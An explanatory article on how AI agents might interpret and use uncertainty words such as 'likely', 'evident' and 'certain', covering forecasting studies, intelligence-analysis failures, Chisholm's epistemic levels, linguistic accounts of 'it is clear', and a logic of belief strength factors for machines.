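# How AI agents can reason and communicate with words of uncertainty such as "evident" and "certain"

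## Why would an AI agent need words like "evident" and "certain"?

Uncertainty expressions are words and phrases such as "certain", "evident", "likely" and "doubtful". People use them all the time to say how sure they are, or how likely something is, and seldom give a numerical probability instead. An artificial agent that works with people, whether it drives a car or answers questions, therefore has to understand these expressions and use them itself.

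*Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light. The light turns green, but a car approaching from the left is speeding up toward its own light, which has just turned red. The waiting driver thinks it "highly likely" that the other car will run the light, and stays put despite having the right of way. The driver reaches this belief without calculating how often cars that accelerate toward a red light run it, though in principle someone could do so from recorded cases. The belief is strong enough to act on, but it allows that the other car may brake at the last second. Giancola claims that autonomous agents need to be able to model this kind of reasoning to deal well with people who use it.

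The driver believes a proposition, a claim that is either true or false, in this case that the other car will run the light. The strength of that belief is called a degree of belief. Probability is the standard way to put a number on it, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (sure), with fixed rules for combining the numbers. Some probabilities can be estimated by counting, as when one infers a roulette ball's chance of landing on red from how often it has done so before (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2014). A unique event has no such record. The car at the light is an intermediate case, because plenty of cars have run lights but it isn't clear which of them resemble this one.

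"Likely" is roughly a word about probability, while "evident" and "certain" seem to be at least partly about how good one's reasons are. People can give the same probability with strong reasons or with almost none. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) points out that most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads and be highly confident in that estimate. Someone who knows nothing about a court case might also say 50 percent, with no confidence at all. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm ranked beliefs by how reasonable it is to hold them, with "certain" at the top and "evident" just below. The logicians discussed here started from that ranking.

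### Interpreting, reasoning and reporting

An agent in the waiting car might have to deal with "likely" in three ways. It may have to interpret the word when a passenger says that the other driver is likely to run the light. It may have to make a decision based on several beliefs of unequal strength. And if the passenger asks why the car isn't moving, it may have to choose an expression that conveys reasonably well how strong its belief was. Intelligence analysts do all three as part of their job, and their failures show how much harm mistakes can do.

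Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 percent. Their written report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy misread it to mean that the odds were favorable, and authorized the invasion. One can blame the writer as easily as the reader, but an agent that receives such a sentence has no control over its wording. The best it can do is recognize that "fair" could mean a wide range of probabilities, and ask what the writer meant.

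The 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was wrong partly because of how analysts reasoned. *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), a chapter by the presidential commission that investigated the failure, says analysts started from the hypothesis that Iraq *probably* still had hidden chemical and biological weapons. The commission thought this starting point was reasonable, but over time the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts came to accept flawed evidence for it and to read contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. The Senate Intelligence Committee similarly concluded, in a passage reprinted by OnTheIssues, that in a few significant instances analysts built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying the earlier uncertainty forward. If a conclusion needs three independent claims, each 70 percent likely, all three hold only about 34 percent of the time. Someone who treats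 each claim as settled before moving on to the next ends up sure of a combination that is probably false.

The same estimate is also an example of choosing the wrong expression. In the classified version, the CIA hedged its judgments and noted the limits of what it knew. The public version turned those judgments into blunt assertions of fact, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, drawing on the Senate committee's findings. Whoever prepared the public version had the right hedges available but left them out, so its readers could not tell how uncertain the CIA had been.

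### Two ways to build the agent

How an agent handles these tasks depends largely on how it is built. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook definition of an artificial agent as something that takes in information about its surroundings, computes something from it, and acts. In a logic-based agent, the computation is automated reasoning. The agent's beliefs are formulas in a formal language, a program derives conclusions from them by explicit rules, and another program can check each derivation. For such an agent to use "likely", somebody has to write down what follows from a likely belief and what doesn't.

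Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020), in *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, sketched how this might have worked in the 2018 crash in which an Uber autonomous car killed a pedestrian. The car's software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. The proposal puts two reasoning programs in the car. One reproduces what the software did. It assigns strength 1, "more likely than not", to the claim that she is standing still, and the same strength to the conclusion that there is no need to brake. The other program keeps the record of her movement and assigns strength 2, "likely", to the claims that she is moving and that the car will hit her. A third program, the adjudicator, compares the two arguments and accepts the stronger one, so the car brakes with about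 4.85 seconds left to avoid her.

That last figure needs some caution. The paper runs only simplified versions of the two proofs and sets the strengths by hand, because the second belief rests on several observations and the first on single ones. That's a sensible reason, but the whole outcome depends on the step from 1 to 2, and a real car would need a general rule for assigning strengths.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, is trained to produce text. It learns to use "likely" and "certain" from an enormous number of examples of people using them. Nobody has to write a rule for either word, which is a large practical advantage but also means there is no rule to inspect. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate the danger with Galactica, a 2022 model for scientific writing whose papers cited references that sounded legitimate but did not exist. Galactica is too old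 to show how often current models do this, but a confident sentence from a language model still doesn't automatically come with a derivation that somebody can check.

Designers can also use a language model as the adjudicator. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), language-model agents challenge and defend beliefs, and a separate language model scores the logic and ethics of each side from 0 to 1. It then rules for the challenge, rules for the rebuttal, or leaves the matter unresolved. This resembles the arrangement for the car, except in how people can question the scores. An engineer can find out why a belief in the car got a 2 and dispute the reason, whereas a language model's explanation for a logic score of 0.8 is more text from the same model.

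### The case for words

People's preference for words is the usual argument for using them, and in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2020) that preference depended on the question. Participants could describe their uncertainty in any form they liked. In spoken interviews, 83 percent of answers used only words when the uncertainty came from missing knowledge (is the Luster a Norwegian fish?), compared with 75 percent for questions about what a person would choose to do, such as giving blood when a neighbor asks, and 36 percent for dice and cards. In a written version with about 200 people online, the shares were 70, 66 and 30 percent. In a third experiment, pie charts gave participants a precise chance for every outcome, and the differences between types of question nearly vanished, with words at about 42 percent overall. So people seem to use words largely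 because what they know is vague, as it is for the driver at the intersection.

People who prefer to express uncertainty in words may still prefer to receive it in numbers. In an older study that Juanchich and Sirota review, 45 percent of participants said they usually preferred words for giving their own opinions, while 70 percent preferred to receive numbers. Other studies, mostly medical, don't show such a clear difference. Still, when an agent reports to a person, the listener's preference is the one that matters.

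A second argument is that many people misread probabilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, wanted a system that ordinary users could follow, and they cite research on jurors as evidence that laypeople struggle with raw probability values. Words may not solve this problem. A listener who misreads "70 percent" may also misread "likely", and the mistake would be harder to notice. People also disagree a good deal about what such words mean. The explanations their proposal allows may be its better part. An agent could tell a user that believing a claim is more reasonable than believing its opposite, and then explain why.

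They also argue that some beliefs can't be given a meaningful number, such as a belief about someone else's belief ("I believe that Jack believes..."). They would rank such beliefs by how easily the agent can derive them from what it already knows. A defender of numbers could point out that an agent can always name the odds at which it would bet, but the agent needs some way to arrive at those odds. If it has only a ranking, an invented probability such as 0.62 adds no information.

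Words can also imply a recommendation, which numbers do badly. In an experiment in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and numeric probabilities did the reverse. "There's some chance he'll stop" and "it's doubtful he'll stop" could describe the same odds, but only one sounds like advice to wait. Such implied advice is useful in a warning but hazardous in a report that should leave the decision to the reader.

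### The case for numbers

If a forecaster calls an event "likely" or gives it a 70 percent chance, and it doesn't happen, it's hard to say whether the forecaster made a mistake. But with many 70 percent forecasts, we can count how many came true. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70 in every 100 claims made at 70 percent come true, and likewise for other levels of confidence. A related measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event 60 percent scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

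Friedman and colleagues used this score to estimate how much accuracy is lost when forecasts are expressed in words instead of numbers. They took 888,328 numeric forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics, rounded each one to the midpoint of the range that a word might stand for, and scored them again. The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average, for everyone and for "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of performers each year.

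| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven terms, official US ranges of 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven terms, equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two categories, as with "we judge" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Most forecasters lose almost no accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to seven well-chosen terms. The superforecasters' losses look dramatic partly because their scores were so low that a small absolute error makes a large percentage, and their median losses are much smaller (1.7 percent with the official ranges). But the exercise makes words look better than they are in practice, because nobody in it had to interpret one. The rounding assumes a reader who knows exactly which range each term covers, and Kennedy had no table of those ranges.

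The study is also relevant to the claim that some beliefs have no number. The tournament's questions were about particular elections and possible nuclear tests, and few had a usable record of past frequencies. Even so, rounding the forecasters' exact percentages lost information. So although people get by without a number at the red light, the lack of a frequency there doesn't show that a number would be worthless.

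Numbers also come with rules for combining them. The 34 percent for three uncertain claims came from multiplying their probabilities, but an agent can't multiply "probably" by "probably" unless someone has defined the result. Giancola's cognitive likelihood, a scale of eleven grades of belief, is one attempt to give words such rules. An agent could also keep numbers internally and speak in words, or give both, which is close to what Friedman and colleagues recommend to foreign policy analysts.

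### Sound reasoning and ordinary usage

Any of these designs needs a mapping between the words and the agent's degrees of belief. The mapping has to keep the agent's reasoning sound, so that it never holds a conclusion more strongly than its premises support, and it has to give the words roughly the meanings they have for the people the agent talks to. Sound reasoning doesn't require familiar words, since a logician can label the grades of belief arbitrarily or not at all. A language model that imitates human speech perfectly might use the words as people do and still reason unsoundly.

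The demands can conflict, because people don't always reason soundly with these words. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) ran eight studies with 7,334 participants on how people combine two advisers' forecasts. People typically average two numerical forecasts, but when both advisers say "likely", they tend to conclude "very likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) describes a version with stock prices. After two forecasts of 60 to 69 percent, most listeners settled on that range, but after two of "rather likely", many moved up to "quite likely" or even "very likely". Below the midpoint, the shift was downward, from "rather unlikely" toward "quite unlikely".

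The correct answer depends on where the advisers got their information. If both read the same report, the second forecast adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 60 percent. If their evidence is independent and the event started out at even odds, each forecast of 60 percent multiplies the odds by 3 to 2. Two forecasts then give odds of 9 to 4, or about 69 percent, so the estimate should rise whether the advisers use numbers or words. Raising it for words but not for numbers is wrong when the advisers know the same things in both cases. People can't be counted on to check for independence. Strueder and Windschitl note that earlier research, mostly with numeric forecasts, found people often insensitive to how independent their advisers were.

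When two people each say that something is "likely", human listeners tend to conclude that it is "very likely". An agent that copies this habit will sometimes count the same evidence twice. But if the agent correctly answers "likely", a listener who expected "very likely" may wonder which of the two people it doubts.

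## What does it mean for something to be evident or certain?

The word "likely" alone isn't enough to tell whether two reports of "likely" add up to "very likely", because that depends on the evidence behind each report. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm developed a vocabulary that is about evidence. In his textbook *Theory of Knowledge* (1966, heavily revised in 1977 and 1989), an epistemic level such as "evident" or "certain" reflects how reasonable it is for a person to believe something given their evidence, not how strongly they believe it.

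Chisholm needed the levels to explain how knowledge differs from a lucky guess. The traditional answer is that knowledge is justified true belief, but people tend to explain "justified" by appealing to knowledge, so the answer risks being circular. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm*, he hoped to avoid this by defining every level from a single comparison and then picking out the level that knowledge requires, which is the evident. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a true and evident belief can still be lucky, and Chisholm later added conditions for knowledge.

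### One comparison

A person who considers a proposition can believe it, disbelieve it (that is, believe its negation) or withhold judgment. The theist, the atheist and the agnostic take these three positions on the existence of God. Chisholm uses "more reasonable than" to rank such attitudes for a particular person at a particular time, even when they concern different propositions. For example, believing that the light is red may be more reasonable for someone than believing that the next driver will stop for it.

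Chisholm doesn't define this reasonableness ordering, but he does explain it. Anyone who considers a question has two aims, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false, and the more reasonable attitude is the one that serves these aims better. Both aims matter, because someone who withheld judgment about everything would avoid every error but also miss every truth. The same encyclopedia article compares these aims to advice that a gambler should win many bets and lose few.

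The 1977 edition also gives rules for the ordering. It is asymmetric: if one attitude is more reasonable than another, the second is not more reasonable than the first. It is also transitive: if one attitude is more reasonable than a second, and the second is more reasonable than a third, the first is more reasonable than the third. Finally, if withholding judgment is not more reasonable than believing, then believing is more reasonable than disbelieving.

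It follows that withholding judgment is always more reasonable than at least one of believing and disbelieving, and sometimes more reasonable than both. If it were more reasonable than neither, the last rule would make believing more reasonable than disbelieving. The same rule, applied to the negation, would make disbelieving more reasonable than believing. These cannot both be true, because "more reasonable than" is asymmetric.

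### From "counterbalanced" to "certain"

B(p) means believing p, W(p) means withholding judgment about p, ¬p means the negation of p, and > means "is more reasonable than". The table lists the levels for one person at one time, from highest to lowest. The top five are Chisholm's from 1977, and "counterbalanced" is the zero point of the 1989 edition.

| Level | Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
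| Certain | p is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe than p | B(p) > W(p), and there is no q such that B(q) > B(p) |
| Evident | p is beyond reasonable doubt, and only what is certain is more reasonable to believe than p | B(p) > W(p), and for every q, if B(q) > B(p), then q is certain |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing p is more reasonable than withholding judgment | B(p) > W(p) |
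| Acceptable | Withholding judgment is not more reasonable than believing p | not W(p) > B(p) |
| Some presumption in its favor | Believing p is more reasonable than disbelieving it | B(p) > B(¬p) |
| Counterbalanced | Neither believing nor disbelieving p is more reasonable than the other | neither B(p) > B(¬p) nor B(¬p) > B(p) |

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting to cross a road when the light for cars turns red. A car is approaching, still too far away for the pedestrian to read its license plate. "The plate ends in an even digit" is counterbalanced, and it is sensible to withhold judgment. "The driver will stop" has some presumption in its favor, since most drivers stop at red lights, but withholding judgment is still more reasonable. (Chisholm's own example was the claim that the Pope will be in Rome on a particular day five years from now.) When the car starts to slow down, believing that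 the driver will stop may become just as reasonable as withholding judgment, which makes the claim acceptable. Once the car has almost stopped at the line, the claim is beyond reasonable doubt. "The light is red" is evident to a pedestrian looking straight at it, and "I seem to see a red light" is certain.

Above the zero point, whatever has one level also has every level below it. What is certain is evident, because no claim is more reasonable to accept. What is beyond reasonable doubt is acceptable, because "more reasonable than" is asymmetric, and by the last of the 1977 rules, whatever is acceptable has some presumption in its favor. The reverse doesn't hold, since the claim about the distant car has some presumption in its favor but isn't yet acceptable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord nonetheless put "acceptable" at the bottom of their strength factors, below "some presumption in favor",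 which is the opposite of Chisholm's order.

The definitions don't determine how much the car has to slow down. Chisholm had separate principles for that, which connect kinds of experience to levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* lists nine from the 1966 edition. One concerns qualities people can sense, such as red. If someone believes they perceive something red, it is evident to them that something is red, unless the wider situation overrides this. It does for a person who has knowingly taken a hallucinogen, and presumably for a pedestrian who knows that low sun can make an unlit lamp look lit.

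The belief "I seem to see a red light" needs no further evidence, because seeming to see the light is itself the reason for holding it. But none of Chisholm's 1966 principles makes a belief about the past evident, so under them a pedestrian who remembers that the light was green a minute ago wouldn't know that it was. Chisholm surely didn't want this result, and the gap means that the book doesn't provide a finished set of rules.

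### Why "evident" stops short of "certain"

In 1966 Chisholm defined "evident" exactly as he later defined "certain". Dascal and Amir point out in *Inadequacies of Chisholm's Definitions of the Evident* that, since knowledge had to be evident, people could know something only if nothing else was more reasonable for them to believe. That excludes most of what anyone would claim to know. The pedestrian has slightly better reason to believe "I seem to see a red light" than "the light is red", so they wouldn't know that the light is red.

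Something can be beyond reasonable doubt without being known. If we saw the President in Washington yesterday, and the President is usually there, it may be beyond reasonable doubt that the President is there today, but Chisholm thought we still wouldn't know it. So in 1977 he placed the evident above what is merely beyond reasonable doubt, with only the certain ranking higher.

This has the odd consequence that if two propositions are evident but not certain, neither can be more reasonable than the other, because the more reasonable one would have to be certain. Dascal and Amir cite the philosopher Wasserman's objection that knowledge would then come in only two degrees, and nothing we know about the outside world would be more reasonable than anything else we know about it. "The light is red" would have to be exactly as reasonable for the pedestrian as "I have two hands". If the claim about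 hands is even slightly more reasonable, and isn't certain, then the pedestrian doesn't know that the light is red.

Dascal and Amir's own argument that the evident has degrees seems weaker. They assume that a true and evident proposition is more reasonable to accept than a false and evident one. But Chisholm's ordering depends on the evidence available to the person, and two beliefs can have equally good evidence even if one of them is false.

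Chisholm revised his definition again in a 1979 paper, calling a proposition evident if it is beyond reasonable doubt and no combination of propositions acceptable to the person tends to confirm its negation. Dascal and Amir try to prove that this definition makes everything beyond reasonable doubt evident, but their proof appears to skip a condition. Chisholm defined evidence as tending to confirm a claim if it would give the claim some presumption for a person who had only that evidence. Suppose the pedestrian sees a car drive straight through, and most cars that do so have a green light. Those facts alone tend to confirm that the light isn't red, even if the pedestrian has plenty of other evidence that it is. "The light is red" could then be beyond reasonable doubt without being evident, so the 1979 definition seems, if anything, too strict.

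*Rodericka M. Chisholma Theory of Knowledge nareszcie po polsku* (Dębowski, 1994), a review of the Polish translation, lists the thirteen levels in the 1989 edition. "Obvious" is new, between "evident" and "certain". "Epistemically in the clear" replaces "acceptable", and "probable" is the lowest positive level. Six negative levels mirror the positive ones, down to "certainly false", and a proposition's negative level depends on the standing of its negation. If it is evident that the light isn't green, then "the light is green" is evidently false. Giancola's eleven-grade scale is symmetrical around zero in the same way.

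A designer who wants to use "evident" in Chisholm's sense therefore has to name the edition. Logicians working on this topic have mostly used the 1977 edition, and "evident" and "certain" have their 1977 meanings below unless another year is given.

### Why the levels are not probabilities

A claim can be highly probable without having a high epistemic standing, which is a problem for translating the levels into numbers, such as 1 for "certain" and perhaps 0.95 for "evident". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* compares a lottery ticket that has one chance in a million of winning with a car that its owner parked five minutes ago. "This ticket will lose" is a typical example of a claim that is very probable but not certain, while "My car is in the parking lot" seems at least a candidate for certainty. In a large enough lottery, "This ticket will lose" would be the more probable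 claim, but most people would presumably still hesitate to call it certain.

Withholding judgment has no obvious counterpart among probabilities either, because someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.5 has made an estimate rather than declined to make one. The ordering also shows only that one belief is more reasonable than another, not by how much.

The levels can distinguish a fair coin from an unfamiliar court case, which a bare probability can't do. "The coin will land heads" and "the plaintiff will win" are both counterbalanced, but the levels also apply to claims *about* chances. "The chance of heads is 50 percent" can be evident, while "the plaintiff's chance is 50 percent" has hardly any presumption in its favor. An agent could report both the chance and how well founded that estimate is.

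### Feeling certain and being certain

In ordinary English, "certain" can mean that a person is fully convinced, whatever the evidence. Chisholm deliberately set aside this meaning, which is called psychological certainty. A proposition is epistemically certain when it has the highest standing that evidence can give it. In *Certainty*, Moon gives the example of Fred, who is fully convinced that all vaccines are dangerous but has no good evidence for it. We can truly say "Fred is certain that all vaccines are dangerous", but not "it is certain that all vaccines are dangerous".

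Grammar can help an agent interpret the word "certain". Beddor (2020) observes in *New Work for Certainty* that saying a *person* is certain usually conveys conviction, while "it is certain that" usually conveys something about the evidence. A passenger who says "I'm certain the light was red" has mainly reported a state of mind, so the agent may still want to ask how well the passenger could see.

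Something can also be epistemically certain for a person who is not psychologically certain of it, because a person may have conclusive evidence and fail to realize it. Moon adopts Beddor's proposal that something is epistemically certain for a person if and only if the person ought to be psychologically certain of it.

Even psychological certainty is hard to measure. If it is a feeling of conviction, people aren't certain that 2 + 2 = 4 while they are thinking about something else. If it is a willingness to bet at any stakes, people are certain of almost nothing. The encyclopedia article on certainty notes that many people wouldn't bet their family's lives on "all bachelors are unmarried." Descartes used the term "moral certainty" for a weaker certainty that is sufficient for the conduct of life, even though the belief could conceivably be false. That may be closer to what a passenger wants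 from an agent that says it is certain.

### Rival accounts of certainty

Many philosophers have explained epistemic certainty without Chisholm's ordering. One long-standing idea is that a belief is certain if the person can't doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) raises a dilemma for this idea. If the person has no good reason for being unable to doubt the belief, the certainty is only psychological. If they do have good reasons, those reasons make the belief certain, and the inability to doubt it is just a result.

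The philosopher Peter Klein proposed a more careful version, in which neither further information nor any truth the person is unaware of could weaken the support for the belief. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a person who sees what looks like a hawk far away, while a guardian angel destroys everything nearby that could be mistaken for one. No truth about lookalikes can then weaken the belief, but the person's view of the bird is still as poor as before, so they are no closer to certainty.

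Others say that a belief is certain if it couldn't be mistaken. But then any belief in a necessary truth counts as certain, even a guess. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is necessarily true if it is true at all. If it is true, someone who believed it because of a dream could not be mistaken, but would hardly be certain in any useful sense. We could fix this by requiring that the person's grounds guarantee the truth of the belief. But then the grounds themselves have to be certain, and we still need to explain what makes them certain.

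Defining a certain belief as one that has probability 1 on the available evidence raises three problems, although it looks like the most convenient account for a machine. First, it runs into the same regress, since the evidence can confer probability 1 only if it has probability 1 itself. Second, standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, including those that nobody has proved, so an agent following it should bet on them at any stakes. Third, under the usual rule for updating on new evidence, a claim with probability 1 keeps it forever. If an agent gives "the light is red" probability 1 and later learns that the glow was a reflection, it cannot lower that probability. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, reject that updating rule for this sort of reason, but an agent that uses it should be very reluctant to assign probability 1.

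Peter Unger argued in 1975 that hardly anyone is ever certain of anything. He compared "certain" to "flat". A surface is flat only if it has no bumps at all, and almost every surface has some under a microscope. Similarly, almost every belief leaves some room for doubt. Moon describes the reply that the standard varies with the situation. A satellite's antenna with a tiny dent isn't straight, but a television antenna with the same dent is straight enough. Likewise, a driver can be certain that it's raining without ruling out that the whole world is an illusion. This reply fits how people talk, and it means that an agent can't use one fixed threshold for "certain" that suits both a weather report and a reactor alarm.

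### What does "it is clear" add?

While philosophers ask what makes something certain or evident for a person, linguists have asked what speakers accomplish by saying so, mostly by studying the word "clear". *Clarity and the Grammar of Skepticism* (Barker, 2009) starts with two photographs, one of Abby in a white lab coat with a stethoscope around her neck, and one of Nawal in ordinary clothes. Two people looking at the photographs might say "it is clear that Abby is a doctor". They can't say this about Nawal, even if one of them knows that she is a doctor, because the evidence has to be available to everyone concerned.

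That leads to a puzzle, which Barker and Taranto raised in 2003. If both people have the evidence, and it is good enough, both should already have concluded that Abby is a doctor. "It is clear that Abby is a doctor" then seems uninformative whenever it is true. Barker and Taranto answered that the sentence informs people about each other, by conveying that everyone in the conversation believes that Abby is a doctor.

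Barker later rejected this answer, because shared belief isn't enough. Two devout people might admire an octopus's eye and regard its complexity as a good but inconclusive argument for a designer. Both are fully convinced that God exists, but their evidence doesn't make this *clear*. Barker proposes instead that the speaker is setting a standard, by conveying that a lab coat and a stethoscope are enough, for present purposes, to conclude that someone is a doctor. This would explain why "it is clear that" works best in borderline cases. It would be odd to say "It is clear that Abby is wearing a stethoscope", because anyone can see it.

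Crone, in *Asserting Clarity & Managing Awareness*, thinks the puzzle is less general than it looks, because something is always clear *to* someone and *from* some evidence, even if the speaker mentions neither. When a journalist writes that it is clear who won a political crisis, the journalist probably means that it is clear to experts, and readers learn something. Crone also describes a difficulty for Barker that the linguist Bronnikov raised. A woman in a white coat and stethoscope walks by, and someone says it is clear she's a doctor. Then a man walks by in the same outfit, and it's natural to say it is clear he is a doctor too. The first remark had already set the standard, so the second must do something else. Bronnikov suggests that it invites the listener to draw a conclusion they haven't yet drawn, while Crone suggests that it draws attention to a possibility the listener wasn't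 considering.

These proposals may all be right about some uses. In all of them, "it is clear" concerns evidence and who has it, not just how likely something is. Barker groups "clear" with "obvious" and "apparent", and "evident" seems to belong there too, since it would be just as wrong to say "it is evident that Nawal is a doctor" based on the photograph.

If so, ordinary "evident" differs from Chisholm's in two ways that matter to an agent. Chisholm's levels belong to one person at a time. In his sense, it may be evident to a car that a traffic light is red because its camera has an unobstructed view. The car shouldn't tell a passenger whose view is blocked that this "is evident", but it could say that it is clear from the camera. "Must" is another option because it doesn't require shared evidence. In Barker's example, a speaker who alone knows when John left says, "John must be home by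 now".

The other difference is that Chisholm's standard examples of the evident are things that people plainly perceive, such as the stethoscope, and "it is clear" sounds strange in those cases. In conversation, people use the phrase for conclusions that go slightly beyond what everyone can see, so a listener may infer that the matter is slightly open. An agent that adds "it is evident that" to its best-supported observations, as in "it is evident that the light is red", might sound *less* sure than if it had said "the light is red".

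"Certain" has a similar relation to plain assertion. "It's raining, but it's not certain that it's raining" sounds as if the speaker is taking something back, and Moon reports that some philosophers therefore think people should assert only what is certain. Others think knowledge is enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia article cites experiments by John Turri in which ordinary speakers judged assertions by that lower standard. Either way, a flat statement already conveys a lot of confidence. Unlike Chisholm's "certain", the ordinary word also comes in degrees, since "it's 99 percent certain that the Mets will win" seems interchangeable with "it's 99 percent likely".

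### Is the ordering good enough to build on?

All of Chisholm's definitions rest on "more reasonable than", which he left undefined. That alone isn't a serious problem, since every system of definitions needs some undefined terms, such as "point" in geometry. But Chisholm also tried to explain the comparison in terms of intellectual duty, and that explanation is open to objection. Alvin Plantinga, in the Gifford Lectures' *Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, notes that if the duty is to try to have many true beliefs and few false ones, a person could fulfill it by thinking only about arithmetical truths like *n* + 1 > *n*.

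Plantinga's other objection concerns certainty, the top level of Chisholm's scale. According to Chisholm, a person who is sad and considers whether they are sad can't fail to believe it, and the belief is certain. But it's hard to see how someone fulfills a duty by believing what they can't help believing. The same problem arises for "I seem to see a red light." A defender can drop the talk of duty and keep the ordering and its rules. This seems right, but it leaves a programmer with no method for deciding which of two beliefs is more reasonable, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have to supply one from probabilities and proofs.

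A further objection is that whether a belief is certain or evident depends on what else the person believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia article gives the example of two people with equally good justification for the same belief. It is certain for one of them, who has no better-supported belief, but not for the other, who has a slightly better-supported belief about something else. An agent can also stop knowing something by learning an unrelated fact. Suppose that an agent's best-supported belief is *p*, which is therefore certain, and that only *p* is better supported than *r*, which is therefore evident. The agent then learns *q*, which is unrelated to *r* and better supported than *p*. Now *q* is certain and *p* is only evident, so *r* is no longer evident, and no longer known, because *p* is better supported than *r* without being certain.

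Chisholm could reply that this never happens to people, because everyone always has beliefs about how things seem to them and about some simple truths of logic, and no belief could be more reasonable than those. That's plausible for people, but an artificial agent has such a maximum only if its designer sets one, for example by reserving the top level for logical truths and the raw record of its own sensors.

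The ordering may also be incomplete, because the 1977 rules don't guarantee that two beliefs are always comparable. For example, believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon and believing that whales are mammals might be equally reasonable. Or the evidence for them might be so different in kind that neither belief is more reasonable and they aren't equal either. The lower levels mostly avoid this problem because they only require comparing attitudes to the *same* proposition, while "evident" and "certain" require comparing a belief with everything else the person might believe.

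In the 1977 edition, a belief that is beyond reasonable doubt is certain if no other belief is more justified, so a belief that can't be compared with its competitors is certain by default. In the 1989 edition, a certain belief must be at least as justified as every other, so if two beliefs at the top can't be compared, neither is certain. The 1989 edition also requires that holding the belief be more justified than withholding judgment about any proposition, including whether the number of people alive right now is even. The Stanford Encyclopedia article doubts that any belief could pass this test, since withholding judgment on that question is about as justified as an attitude can be.

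One could stipulate that all beliefs are comparable. A system that ranks beliefs by probability makes any two comparable if it has a probability for each, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But such a system can rank the belief about Caesar against the one about whales only by giving each a probability, and the levels were supposed to be useful when nobody has a probability to give.

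## How can a machine compute with these levels?

To use Chisholm's levels, a machine needs a procedure for deciding which of two beliefs is more reasonable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed one in 2017. Their agent compares the probabilities of the two claims when it has them. When it doesn't, it compares how easily it can prove each claim, or how much it would have to change its assumptions to prove it.

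In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic, a belief has an agent, a time and a strength factor, which is a whole number from 1 to 5. B³(*a*, *t*, *p*) means that agent *a* believes *p* at time *t* with strength 3. The proposition *p* can itself be about someone's beliefs or perceptions, as in "John believes now that Mary perceived that it was raining". Standard theorem provers (programs that search for proofs) can't handle such nested beliefs directly, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch an algorithm that turns each one into a plain statement, labelled with who believes it and when, and gives that to a standard prover.

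The strength factors are "acceptable" (1), "some presumption in favor" (2), "beyond reasonable doubt" (3), "evident" (4) and "certain" (5). Their definitions are Chisholm's, but an extra condition puts "acceptable" at the bottom. Under this condition, if believing a claim is more reasonable than believing its negation, then believing it is also more reasonable than *not* believing it. Any claim with some presumption in its favor is therefore acceptable, so the logic can't represent cases like the distant car, where a claim has some presumption in its favor but isn't yet acceptable.

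The paper's conditions may merge two of the levels. Withholding judgment means believing neither a claim nor its negation, and one condition is that a combination is no more reasonable than its parts. So if believing a claim is more reasonable than not believing it, believing it should also be more reasonable than withholding judgment, which is the definition of "beyond reasonable doubt". Almost every claim at level 2 would then rise to level 3. Another condition rules out ties between a claim and its negation, so "the coin will land heads" can't be counterbalanced.

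### Comparing two claims

The agent starts from a knowledge base, the set of statements it takes for granted. How it compares two claims depends on whether it has probabilities for them and whether it can prove them from the knowledge base.

| What the agent has | The more reasonable claim is the one with |
|---|---|
| A probability for both claims | the higher probability |
| No probability for at least one claim, but a proof of both | the cheaper proof |
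| No probability for at least one claim, and no proof of at least one | the smaller change to the knowledge base that would allow a proof |

These cases cover every possible pair, so in principle the agent can compare any two claims, including the ones about Caesar and whales.

When the agent compares probabilities, only their order matters. Claims with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are both more probable than their negations, so both have some presumption in their favor. The definitions set no probability threshold for "evident", so even 0.99 doesn't guarantee that a claim is evident. This follows Chisholm, but a designer who has good probabilities may not want to lose the difference between 0.51 and 0.99.

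Comparing proofs is meant mainly for beliefs about other people's beliefs. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave open what makes one proof easier than another, which could be the number of steps, the computing time, or the number of different symbols. All of these measure effort, not how well a proof supports its conclusion. If a program checks every step, a fifty-step proof is no less reliable than a two-step proof from the same premises. Judging support by effort is more plausible for people, since they make more mistakes in long arguments.

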